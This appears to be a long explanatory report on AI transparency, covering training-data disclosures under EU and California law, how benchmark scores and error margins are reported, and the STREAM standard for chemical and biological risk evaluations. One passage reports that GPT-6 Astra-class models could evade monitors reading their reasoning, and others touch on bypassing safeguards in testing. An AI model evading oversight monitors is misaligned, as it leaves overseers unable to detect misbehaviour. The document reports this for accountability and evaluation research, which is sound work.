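A usable entry gives readers information they can act on. A publisher can download FineWeb and search it for its own articles, and a website owner can exclude IBMCrawlerBot. IBM says its crawler checks every address against robots.txt, the file in which website owners specify what crawlers may copy. The Grok 4.5 entry on public datasets gives a publisher nothing to search. Where the template requires a list of domains, SpacexAI wrote that the largest ones "may comprise a mix of publicly available information", although the company presumably knows which sites it crawled.

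Some of the Grok 4.5 entries are useful, though. Users can learn from them that the company may train on their conversations, depending on their privacy settings. IBM's entries also have limits. Its figures for each language's share cover the documents before the final selection for training, so the model may have been trained on a different mixture.

IBM may also have fallen short of its EU duties, despite its openness in the index. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker run by researchers in Dublin, lists several Granite 4 models that seem to need an EU summary but for which the lab couldn't find one.

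Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), researchers from the lab and Mozilla, also graded the summaries. Their paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, applied 242 checks to the five documents they could find that January. Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered one question about its data by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft hadn't labelled the document as an EU summary, so it may not have meant it as one.

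A company can get a high score without telling the public much. Bria AI got an A for usefulness partly because it trains its image model only on licensed data, and the template requires companies to disclose very little about such data.

More companies published summaries as enforcement approached. By August 7, 2026, the lab had found 39. It reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that none of them listed the domains the developer had crawled. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which edition, so outsiders couldn't tell which pages were in it. The lab's tracker later covered 80 summaries. Those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got mostly Cs for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

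The lab assigned these grades itself and deliberately rewards optional detail, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law. A missing list of domains is harder to excuse if the developer used a crawler, because the template requires that list. The AI Office began using its new powers on August 24, when it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

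### Why companies withhold this information

Developers mainly argue that their training data is a trade secret. Good data is expensive to find and prepare, and a rival that knew how it was put together could copy it cheaply. xAI described its datasets in its lawsuit as "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

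The argument that disclosure helps rivals is strongest for the exact mixture of data and the filtering methods, which the EU lets developers leave out of the public summary. It is weaker for the names of large public datasets, since rivals can download those too, though even the choice of datasets might give them a hint. IBM uses disclosure as a selling point. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the researcher Heiko Ludwig summed up the message to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". But IBM sells mostly to businesses, which may care more about a model's origins than consumer chatbot users do. A company competing to have the best model also has more to lose by revealing its methods.

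Copyright suits give companies another reason not to disclose their training data sources, since a list could help someone sue. Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. Reddit also sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found nothing in Anthropic's EU summary about which sites it had scraped. However, the summary is meant partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights, and the AI Act makes allowance for trade secrets but not for a company's wish to avoid being sued.

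The third reason is safety and security. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training computation and data, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. An attacker who knew which websites a company crawls could also plant harmful text on them before the next crawl. Security is a fair reason to be careful with some details, but it hardly applies to energy use. The EU has developers give sensitive figures to the AI Office in confidence.

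### xAI's suit against California

California's Assembly Bill 2013, a training data law separate from SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026, and applies to generative AI systems available to Californians. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), developers must describe, among other things, where the data came from, when they collected it, whether they are still collecting it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

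California's law calls for only a "high-level summary". In their first disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions and no details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

xAI sued the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in late December 2025, just before the law took effect. It made three constitutional arguments:

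1. Forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.
2. Forcing it to publish the summary compels speech, which violates the First Amendment.
3. The law is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose.

In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing its training-data law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in early March. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, partly because the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it. But to win on the trade-secret claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose was a trade secret, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the court found this claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency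 Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

The ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires more. xAI could still win with specific evidence about its own datasets. Its EU summary may make this harder, because the company was able to describe Grok 4.5's training data in general terms without naming any dataset.

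xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief that the institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed there on July 22. The institute argued in favour of transparency laws, on the grounds that they loosen large companies' control over what the public knows about AI and help people make informed choices.

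## Reporting capabilities and limitations so that results can be compared

Developers that reveal little about their training data still publish many test scores. Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A score depends on how the tester ran the benchmark as well as on the model. For example, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found that three organisations had reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. If two rival models had scored that far apart, most readers would have concluded that one was much better.

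### What belongs next to a score

Imagine that a developer's new model scores 74% on a benchmark of 500 questions. Readers can compare that with another company's score only if the report also has entries like these:

| Item | A usable entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The November 3 release, with the safeguards that customers get |
| Prompt | Full text in an appendix, with no worked examples |
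| Tools | The model could run code but not search the web |
| Attempts | One per question |
| Reasoning budget | "High" setting, up to 50,000 tokens per question |
| Grader | Software that compares each answer with the key |
| Sample size | All 500 questions |
| Uncertainty | Plus or minus 3.8 points, at 95% confidence |
| Overlap with training data | The developer found six of the questions in the training data; the score without them is 73.7% |

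A model's name often doesn't identify the version. Reuel and colleagues list two scores for Meta's Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects: 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may well have tested different ones. Scores for older models can also change. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warned that its comparison values came from recent snapshots of earlier models and might differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

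Safeguards also affect scores. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks at a computer's command line. According to Digital Applied (2026), 20.9% of the trials triggered a safety refusal, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The score is useful to customers, who would get the same fallback, but it slightly understates what Fable 5 can do without the safeguards. OpenAI ran some of its hacking tests on GPT-6 Astra without the usual safeguards. Those scores help readers judge how dangerous the model could be, but ordinary customers can't get that performance.

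Recent models can also spend longer on a problem before answering, which costs more and usually improves the results. OpenAI plotted GPT-5.6's performance at several levels of effort instead of giving a single score. The plot is more informative than a label like "high", because one company's "high" setting may use far more computation than another's. But more effort doesn't always help. Anthropic had to correct its Fable 5 card because the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "high" effort rather than "max". A company that picks the best setting for each benchmark after seeing the results makes its model look slightly better than it is.

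Comparison tables can mix scores obtained under different conditions. Digital Applied notes that Anthropic copied its rivals' scores from their own cards and didn't rerun the tests. Copying takes little work, and nobody can accuse Anthropic of running a rival's model badly. But neighbouring columns in the table may reflect different prompts, tools and reasoning budgets.

The grader may be software, a human expert or another AI model. AI graders can mark thousands of long answers cheaply, but they make mistakes, and a company that changes its grader may change its scores without improving its model. Errors in setting up a test can also affect scores. OpenAI corrected the scores in the GPT-6 Astra card for HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, after finding a configuration error.

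Overlap between the training data and the test is the hardest of these problems for an outsider to spot, because a model that seems to work out an answer may have memorised it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that earlier exposure had affected the results, so it built a new test from recent material. Astra scored 39.0% on the version covering June to August 2026, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't measure memorisation exactly, but 39% is probably the better guide to how the model would do on a flaw it has never seen.

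### How large a gap has to be

The model that scored 74% would probably get a slightly different score on another 500 questions of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for estimating how much the score would vary. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For this model, it is √(0.74 × 0.26/500), or about 2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3.8 points, so the plausible range is about 70% to 78%.

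Suppose a rival scores 71%, also on 500 questions, with a margin of about 4 points. The margin on the gap between the models is larger than either model's own margin, because both scores are uncertain. Miller's method is to square the two standard errors, add them, take the square root and multiply by 1.96, which gives 5.5 points. So the first model might be anywhere from 8.5 points better to 2.5 points worse. To distinguish a 3-point gap from chance, each company would have needed about 1,700 questions.

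The companies can get a clearer answer from the same 500 questions if they both publish their result on each question as well as their overall percentage. The first model got 370 right and the rival got 355, a gap of 3 points. Suppose they differed on only 45 questions, with the first model right on 30 of those and the rival right on the other 15. The margin of error on the gap then shrinks to 2.6 points, which is small enough to conclude that the first model is ahead. Miller calls this improvement "free" because nobody has to run any more tests.

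The basic formula also assumes that the questions are independent. In DROP, a reading test, many questions concern the same passage, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several answers wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP was three times as large.

Researchers have known how to do these calculations for decades, but according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for them, the field still mostly reports scores without margins. Published margins may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical test pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the 74% score, its real margin would be between 6 and 10 points. Even a correct margin accounts only for chance, not for a different prompt or a leaked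 question.

### One attempt or four

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. Its chance of failing four times in a row is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, so its chance of solving the task at least once in four attempts is about 94%. Two companies with equally good models could truthfully report 50% and 94% if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed four.

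Extra attempts usually help less than this on real benchmarks, because some tasks are much harder than others. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. noze reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. It evidently kept failing on the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 88.0% to 99.2%. Astra leads Sol by 32 points on the first attempt, but comparing Astra's first-attempt score with Sol's score within four would show a lead of only 19 points.

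Reporting the best of four attempts makes sense when the user can tell which attempt worked. A programmer can run four versions of a program and keep the one that passes its tests, but a patient who gets four different answers to a medical question usually can't tell which is right.

Averaging a score over several attempts makes it more precise without raising it. Anthropic averaged most of Fable 5's coding scores over five trials. In one of Miller's examples, averaging four answers to each question halves the variance (the square of the standard error). Collecting more answers can't bring the total reduction in that example above two-thirds, because the choice of questions still involves chance.

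### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two groups of researchers have proposed standard formats for this information, with confusingly similar names. EvalCards, which Dhar and colleagues proposed in November 2025 after reviewing 68 papers, is a short form for the developer to fill in. It has these fields:

- **Modalities:** the types of input and output that the developer tested.
- **Languages:** how many the developer tested, and which.
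- **Capability evaluations:** the ability, the benchmark, the measure and the score, with separate columns for prompts without worked examples and for other prompting methods.
- **Safety evaluations:** the same details for safety tests.
- **Third-party risk assessment:** who did it, what risk they examined, what they found and a link to their report.
- **Developer footnotes:** anything else, such as links to the test code.

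Dhar and colleagues tried to complete the form for three models using public documents. They found 13 benchmark scores for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, but couldn't establish the measure or the prompting method for any of them. The developer of OLMo 2, an open model, averaged the results from six safety datasets into one score, so readers couldn't see how the model did on toxicity or bias. For Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, the release blog mentioned training in 119 languages but didn't make clear which ones the developer had tested.

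The form would have exposed all of these gaps. But it has no dedicated field for the margin of error, the reasoning budget or overlap with the training data, so a developer could complete it without readers being able to tell whether a score of 74% shows better performance than 71%. Dhar and colleagues call the format preliminary and don't name any developer that uses it.

Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues published in June 2026, requires much less of developers. Its software gathers results that are already public, matches up the different names for each model and benchmark, and shows what is missing. The team based the design on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 10 people (12 according to the paper's main text) who run or use evaluations. The framework covers five stages of a test: design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication.

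The software also traces each score to its source. A score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH", for instance, turns out to be for accuracy on the advanced problems in MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Readers can choose a plain-language summary or a detailed view for researchers. Each card has four signals:

1. **Reproducibility:** whether the report includes the basic settings needed to rerun the test. These are the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of AI agents also need the plan and limits of the evaluation.
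2. **Completeness:** how many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results have entries.
3. **Provenance:** whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries.
4. **Comparability:** whether scores for the same model differ by more than 5% between set-ups or organisations.

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its fields filled in. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported results, so outsiders had nothing to compare them with. Several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them.

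Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. For the 180 pairings where both had reported results, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The collection is incomplete, and a blank may mean that the software missed a setting published elsewhere. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, a 5-point difference is about eight problems. Even so, readers of a typical leaderboard would face the same blanks, and the range of scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 is too wide to be explained by chance.

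Reuel and colleagues worry that companies will present a high completeness score as evidence of good testing. The score also leaves out checks for overlap with the training data, which the team plans to add.

The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Evaluation Cards, runs the system publicly, and 30 organisations have contributed results. It is working to integrate the cards with platforms such as Hugging Face and is in contact with the American and British government testing bodies. The paper names no developer that publishes its own results as Evaluation Cards, so for now the main users seem to be researchers and policy staff.

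### Describing what goes wrong

A model that scores 74% failed on 26% of the questions, but the score doesn't show whether those failures were harmless or dangerous. An account of a limitation should therefore describe the failure, how often it happened and under what conditions.

Test conditions matter because two tests with the same name can measure different things. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, includes two "hallucination rates". One measures how often a model adds false information when it summarises a document, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 5.3%. The other uses difficult factual questions on which a model can admit that it doesn't know the answer, and the closely related DeepSeek V3.2 scored 82%. The first figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants help summarising patient records, and the second to one that wants answers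 to medical questions.

In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained fairly clearly that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Readers can learn from the overview what went wrong and when, but to compare Astra with another company's model they would also need the failure rate and the exact instructions.

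Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. A model that passes 300 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, it would fail about 10,000 times in a million conversations, assuming users behave like the testers.

Vague summaries can hide exceptions. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on "almost all" of the cybersecurity tests it reported. Readers at least know from "almost" to look for the exceptions, but Anthropic could have named them in a few more words.

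Launch announcements focus on successes. Anthropic announced in November that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. These results show that the models can do very difficult work, but customers also need to know how often they fail at similar tasks and how much human help they need when they succeed.

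Companies' safety results are especially hard to compare because few companies report the same tests. Stanford HAI looked at seven leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that almost all the developers reported results on well-known capability benchmarks. But in a table of nine benchmarks for safety, fairness, factual accuracy and similar qualities, most of the 63 entries were empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards.

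Stanford HAI notes that the companies with empty entries run their own safety evaluations but rarely disclose them in a form that outsiders can compare. A company may have good reason to prefer its own tests, especially for dangerous capabilities, where public test questions can leak into training data. Fairness measures are also hard to standardise, since one that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital.

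These reasons are weaker for tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists manipulation, which Stanford HAI considers easier to apply across models. Outsiders can also fill some of the gap. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source of results for 0.8% of the pairings on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for AI agents. The safety figure may be low partly because developers seldom report results on public safety benchmarks.

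## Reporting tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers can use a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards, while a score on a mathematics benchmark mostly affects the model's reputation. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, describes the usual steps. The developer names a risk in its safety framework and sets a capability threshold for it, then tests whether a new model has reached that threshold. If the model has, and could enable serious harm as it stands, the developer adds safeguards.

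Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons. In September, Anthropic judged that the next version, Fable 5.1, met its CB-1 threshold, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model did not meet the CB-2 threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. It gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

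Companies have a lot of room for judgement when they interpret test scores. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range for the second tier of the company's manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are fair, but readers also need to know whether Anthropic had decided beforehand how to treat a score in that range, and whether it would have discounted a low score because the targets were simulated.

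Low scores are harder to trust on tests for dangerous capabilities than on ordinary benchmarks. Developers work hard to get high scores in mathematics, but a low score in biology lets them release a model with fewer restrictions. The model may have scored low because it lacks the ability, because it refused to answer, or because the testers gave it a poor prompt and too little time. An attacker may put more effort than the testers did into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability.

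The report itself can also be dangerous, since a full account of a weapons test may contain advice on weapons.

### The STREAM standard

The most detailed rules for reporting these tests are in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which covers benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons risks. The team came from organisations including METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research group GovAI, and consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for adding all or most of the further details.

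| Criterion | Minimum | For full credit, add |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | | |
| Threat | The ability tested, the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI abilities that would help | Why the test suits that ability, and its main limits |
| Meaning of a score | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | The score ranges, the reasons for them and whether they predate the test |
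| Example | One question and answer, redacted if necessary | Whether it is typical |
| **Construction and grading** | | |
| Length | Number of questions used | For a shortened test, the original number and how the developer chose |
| Answer format | For example, multiple choice or a written protocol | Unusual scoring rules, and changes to the designer's method |
| Answer key | Who wrote it | Any quality checks |
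| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliations | Number and recruitment |
| Human grading | Instructions, and whether graders knew whose answers they were marking | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
| Human agreement | Whether it was high | A statistic |
| AI grader | Which model | Any modifications |
| AI grading | Instructions and basis for marks | A sample prompt, and how the developer combined repeated grades |
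| Check on AI grader | Whether anyone compared it with experts or another AI grader | A statistic, or the reason for not checking |
| **Elicitation** | | |
| Model version | Which one, its safeguards and whether it matches the released model | If it differs, an estimate of the gap in ability |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and whether testers tried to bypass them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't |
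| Methods | Prompts, sampling, tools and supporting software | Fine detail, including limits on time or tokens |
| **Performance** | | |
| Score | A suitable summary, such as the average or the best run | Why the developer chose it |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error | Number of runs |
| Other conditions | Results with different safeguards or tools, or a statement that there are none | Full figures, or the reason for not testing |
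| **Baseline** | | |
| People tested | Number and qualifications | Recruitment and likely bias |
| Their scores | A suitable summary | Margin of error, and differences from the model's test |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives and time spent |
| If no people, why | A reason | Supporting details |
| If no people, what else | Another point of comparison | Why it is valid, and its main uncertainties |
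| **Interpretation** | | |
| Conclusion | The risk level and its effect on decisions | How much each test and other evidence counted |
| What would have changed it | The results that would have led to a different conclusion | Whether the developer registered them beforehand |
| Forecast | Likely improvement over the next few months, and the effect on risk | The reasoning, and when a later model might cross a threshold |
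| Time to think | Roughly how long the safety team had before release | An estimate in figures |
| Disagreements | Whether there were notable doubts | What they were and how the company handled them |

Some of these criteria are alternatives. For instance, a multiple-choice test needs no graders, and a company that reports a human baseline doesn't need to explain the lack of one. The interpretation criteria apply once to the whole report.

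All the information has to be in the report itself. If a benchmark's paper includes expert scores and the developer doesn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit. This rule spares readers from piecing the evidence together from several documents.

STREAM asks for results both with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards simulates an attacker who has bypassed them. The version with safeguards sometimes scores higher, as it did on two tests of OpenAI's o1. This may be because the extra training that stops a model from refusing can also make it less capable.

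The standard also lets developers withhold material that is too hazardous to publish. They can black out most of an example question if readers can still see how complex the task is. Developers can leave out other sensitive details without losing marks if they give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a relevant statement from that party.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every criterion. This standard is very high, but it covers only the reporting, so a company could meet it by honestly describing a very poor test.

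### How three reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It merged the alternative criteria, leaving 23. At least one report fully met each of eight criteria, and at least one met each of another eight, but only partly. No report met the other seven.

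Reporting on individual tests scored much lower than that combined total. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. The highest score for the reporting of any one test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

The missing details could change a reader's conclusions. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer. SecureBio later ran a harder version in which the model had to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1, an improvement that the easier version did not show. OpenAI could hardly have warned readers of this, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

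Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison favors the model.

None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how they would combine into a higher risk rating.

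All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were marking companies against their own standard, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. The company reports they assessed were among the most detailed of their time. The researchers had the impression that reporting was improving, so the scores may be out of date.

### Other risks and tests with people

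McCaslin's team apparently hasn't updated STREAM or published a version for other risks, although it wrote that extending the standard to cybersecurity would be fairly simple. Most of the criteria would carry over directly, since a model's score on a hacking test also depends on the safeguards, the tools and the effort put into elicitation.

Reporting standards are harder to write for uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without AI. STREAM gives only preliminary advice on them, based on interviews with people who had run such studies. It advises developers to explain how they chose the task, whether they consulted specialists, and what the study couldn't imitate. For safety, participants might make a harmless substance instead of a pathogen, and a study lasting days may miss what a novice could learn in months. Many interviewees doubted that purely written tasks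 were a good guide to real threats.

More recent papers add to this advice:

- **Who took part.** *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting results separately for different groups of users and levels of expertise. Lone attackers gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while a state programme may gain less in relative terms but be able to do more with it.
- **How many took part.** *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends enough participants to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a real danger costs more than a false alarm.
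- **What to call the result.** *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label, because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

### Rewriting a weak entry

Suppose a developer's report says only: "On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the model scored 62%. Experts scored 55%." The comparison sounds alarming, but readers still need to know:

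- **The threat.** Troubleshooting advice matters more if the worry is a novice copying a known virus than if it is a state laboratory that already employs virologists.
- **The safeguards.** If they were on, an attacker who got past them might do better than 62%.
- **The effort.** A score from one afternoon's testing could be far below what the model can do.
- **The experts.** They could be twenty virologists or three chemists answering questions outside their field.
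- **The threshold.** If the company chose it after seeing the score, it could have chosen one that suited its release plans.

A version that complies with STREAM might read:

> The threat is a lone attacker with a biology degree trying to grow and release a known virus. We tested troubleshooting because our advisers consider failed experiments the main obstacle for such a person. Written answers don't show whether the person could do the physical work. We used all 200 questions and the designers' scoring. Each question has ten options, and the model must pick all the correct ones and no others. Two university virologists wrote the answer key and a third checked it. A typical question is: "Cells infected with [redacted] show [redacted] after two days. Which of these changes could explain it?" The correct answer is "B, F and H". We tested a version without refusal training or filters, which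 scores within one point of the released model on general science. It refused no questions, so we didn't try to bypass refusals. Four researchers spent three weeks improving the prompts, which are in the appendix. The model had web search, up to 100,000 tokens per question and one attempt per question in each run, at temperature 1. We used no extra software or fine-tuning. It averaged 62% over ten runs (95% interval: 56% to 68%). We report the average because the runs differed little. Without web search it scored 57% (51% to 63%), and with the public safeguards on it scored 4% (1% to 7%). Twenty virologists with PhDs scored 55% (49% to 61%), also reported as an average to match the model's score. We recruited them through two professional societies, and most work in Europe. Each answered 40 questions in their own specialty, with web access but no AI. They had eight hours, typically spent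 ten minutes per question and earned bonuses for high scores. Before testing, we told the UK AI Security Institute that a score below 40%, the average for biology graduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, but that a higher score would not rule out such ability. We place the model at Level 2 of our framework, based mainly on this test and supported by a trial with novices, and we block these questions for the public. A score below 40% and no improvement among the novices would have meant Level 1. Expert-level results in designing new pathogens would have meant Level 3. We registered both rules with the Institute. Judging by earlier models, better prompting may add five points within six months, which wouldn't change the level. Our next model may reach Level 3. The safety team had 12 days to consider the results, and two of its nine members wanted Level 3 as a precaution.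 Our safety board heard them, kept Level 2 and ordered a retest in three months.

Readers can now see that the alarming comparison between the model and the experts is weaker than it looked, because the margin of error on the 7-point gap is about 8.5 points and the experts answered only questions in their own fields. But the company's decision depended on whether the model's score was low enough to rule out expert-level ability, not on whether it beat the experts. The model scored 62%, well above the 40% cutoff.

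The new entry is much longer than the old one, but a report with a dozen tests would need to state the threat, the standard elicitation methods and the final conclusions only once.

### Anthropic's September biology tests

The table applies the criteria to a recent report, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It also uses details from *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the card's biology section posted on the online forum LessWrong.

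| Criterion | What Anthropic reported | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A well-resourced team using the model in place of rare experts to develop a novel weapon | Clear |
| Model version | The final snapshot unless the card states otherwise | Clear |
| Safeguards | "More permissive safeguards" for Mythos 5.1 in one passage, "no safeguards" in another | Needs settling for each test |
| Limits on the model | For an RNA design task, two hours of tool use, a graphics chip and one million tokens | Specific enough to challenge |
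| Conditions for people | Two to three hours on the same task | Time limit clear |
| Human experts | Three gave feedback on chemical weapons; the reviewers thought there "may" be fewer than ten in all | Total apparently unclear |
| Conclusion | Below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 | Meets at least the minimum |

The entry on limits shows why this detail is worth publishing. The reviewers calculated that a million tokens cost $50 and put a specialist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and suspected that the model could have scored higher with a larger budget. Their prices imply a gap of 6 to 15 times, though money is only a rough way to compare a person's time with a model's. Anthropic could settle whether a larger budget would have raised the score by publishing scores at several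 budgets.

STREAM applies only loosely to the rest of the section, because Anthropic based its verdict mostly on experts' judgements of how the model performed in human-run exercises. There were so few experts that one or two unusual opinions could have swayed the result. The reviewers still agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2. They were more worried that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although METR had tested the model's ability to do AI research.

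### What to publish and what to show only to reviewers

Companies have a serious case for withholding some of this information. A transcript in which the model solves a difficult step in making a weapon would give readers the solution. Prompts that got past the safeguards in testing might also work for an attacker. Anthropic points out that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Companies would be sensible to assume that such people read system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this problem the "transparency-security trade-off", because the openness that makes companies accountable can also help people who would exploit what they learned.

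Companies also have less dramatic reasons. Published questions can leak into training data, and elicitation methods can be commercially valuable.

These arguments are strong for transcripts, prompts and details of pathogens, but much weaker for the number of experts, the margin of error or the number of days the safety team had to think. They also don't explain why none of the three 2025 reports gave an example question, since OpenAI had published a redacted one in 2024. An attacker would also learn little from knowing which results would have changed a company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may leave these out because they prefer to weigh all the evidence together and find it hard to state a rule in advance. Reed and colleagues would accept an indicative list that the company could later revise.

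The usual compromise is to publish what is safe and show the rest to a government body or a trusted reviewer, who then states publicly whether the work was sound. STREAM takes this approach for sensitive details. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that government AI institutes store the plans for uplift studies under restricted access and review the methods before researchers collect any data. A company would then find it difficult to move its threshold after seeing the results, even if the public never saw the plan.

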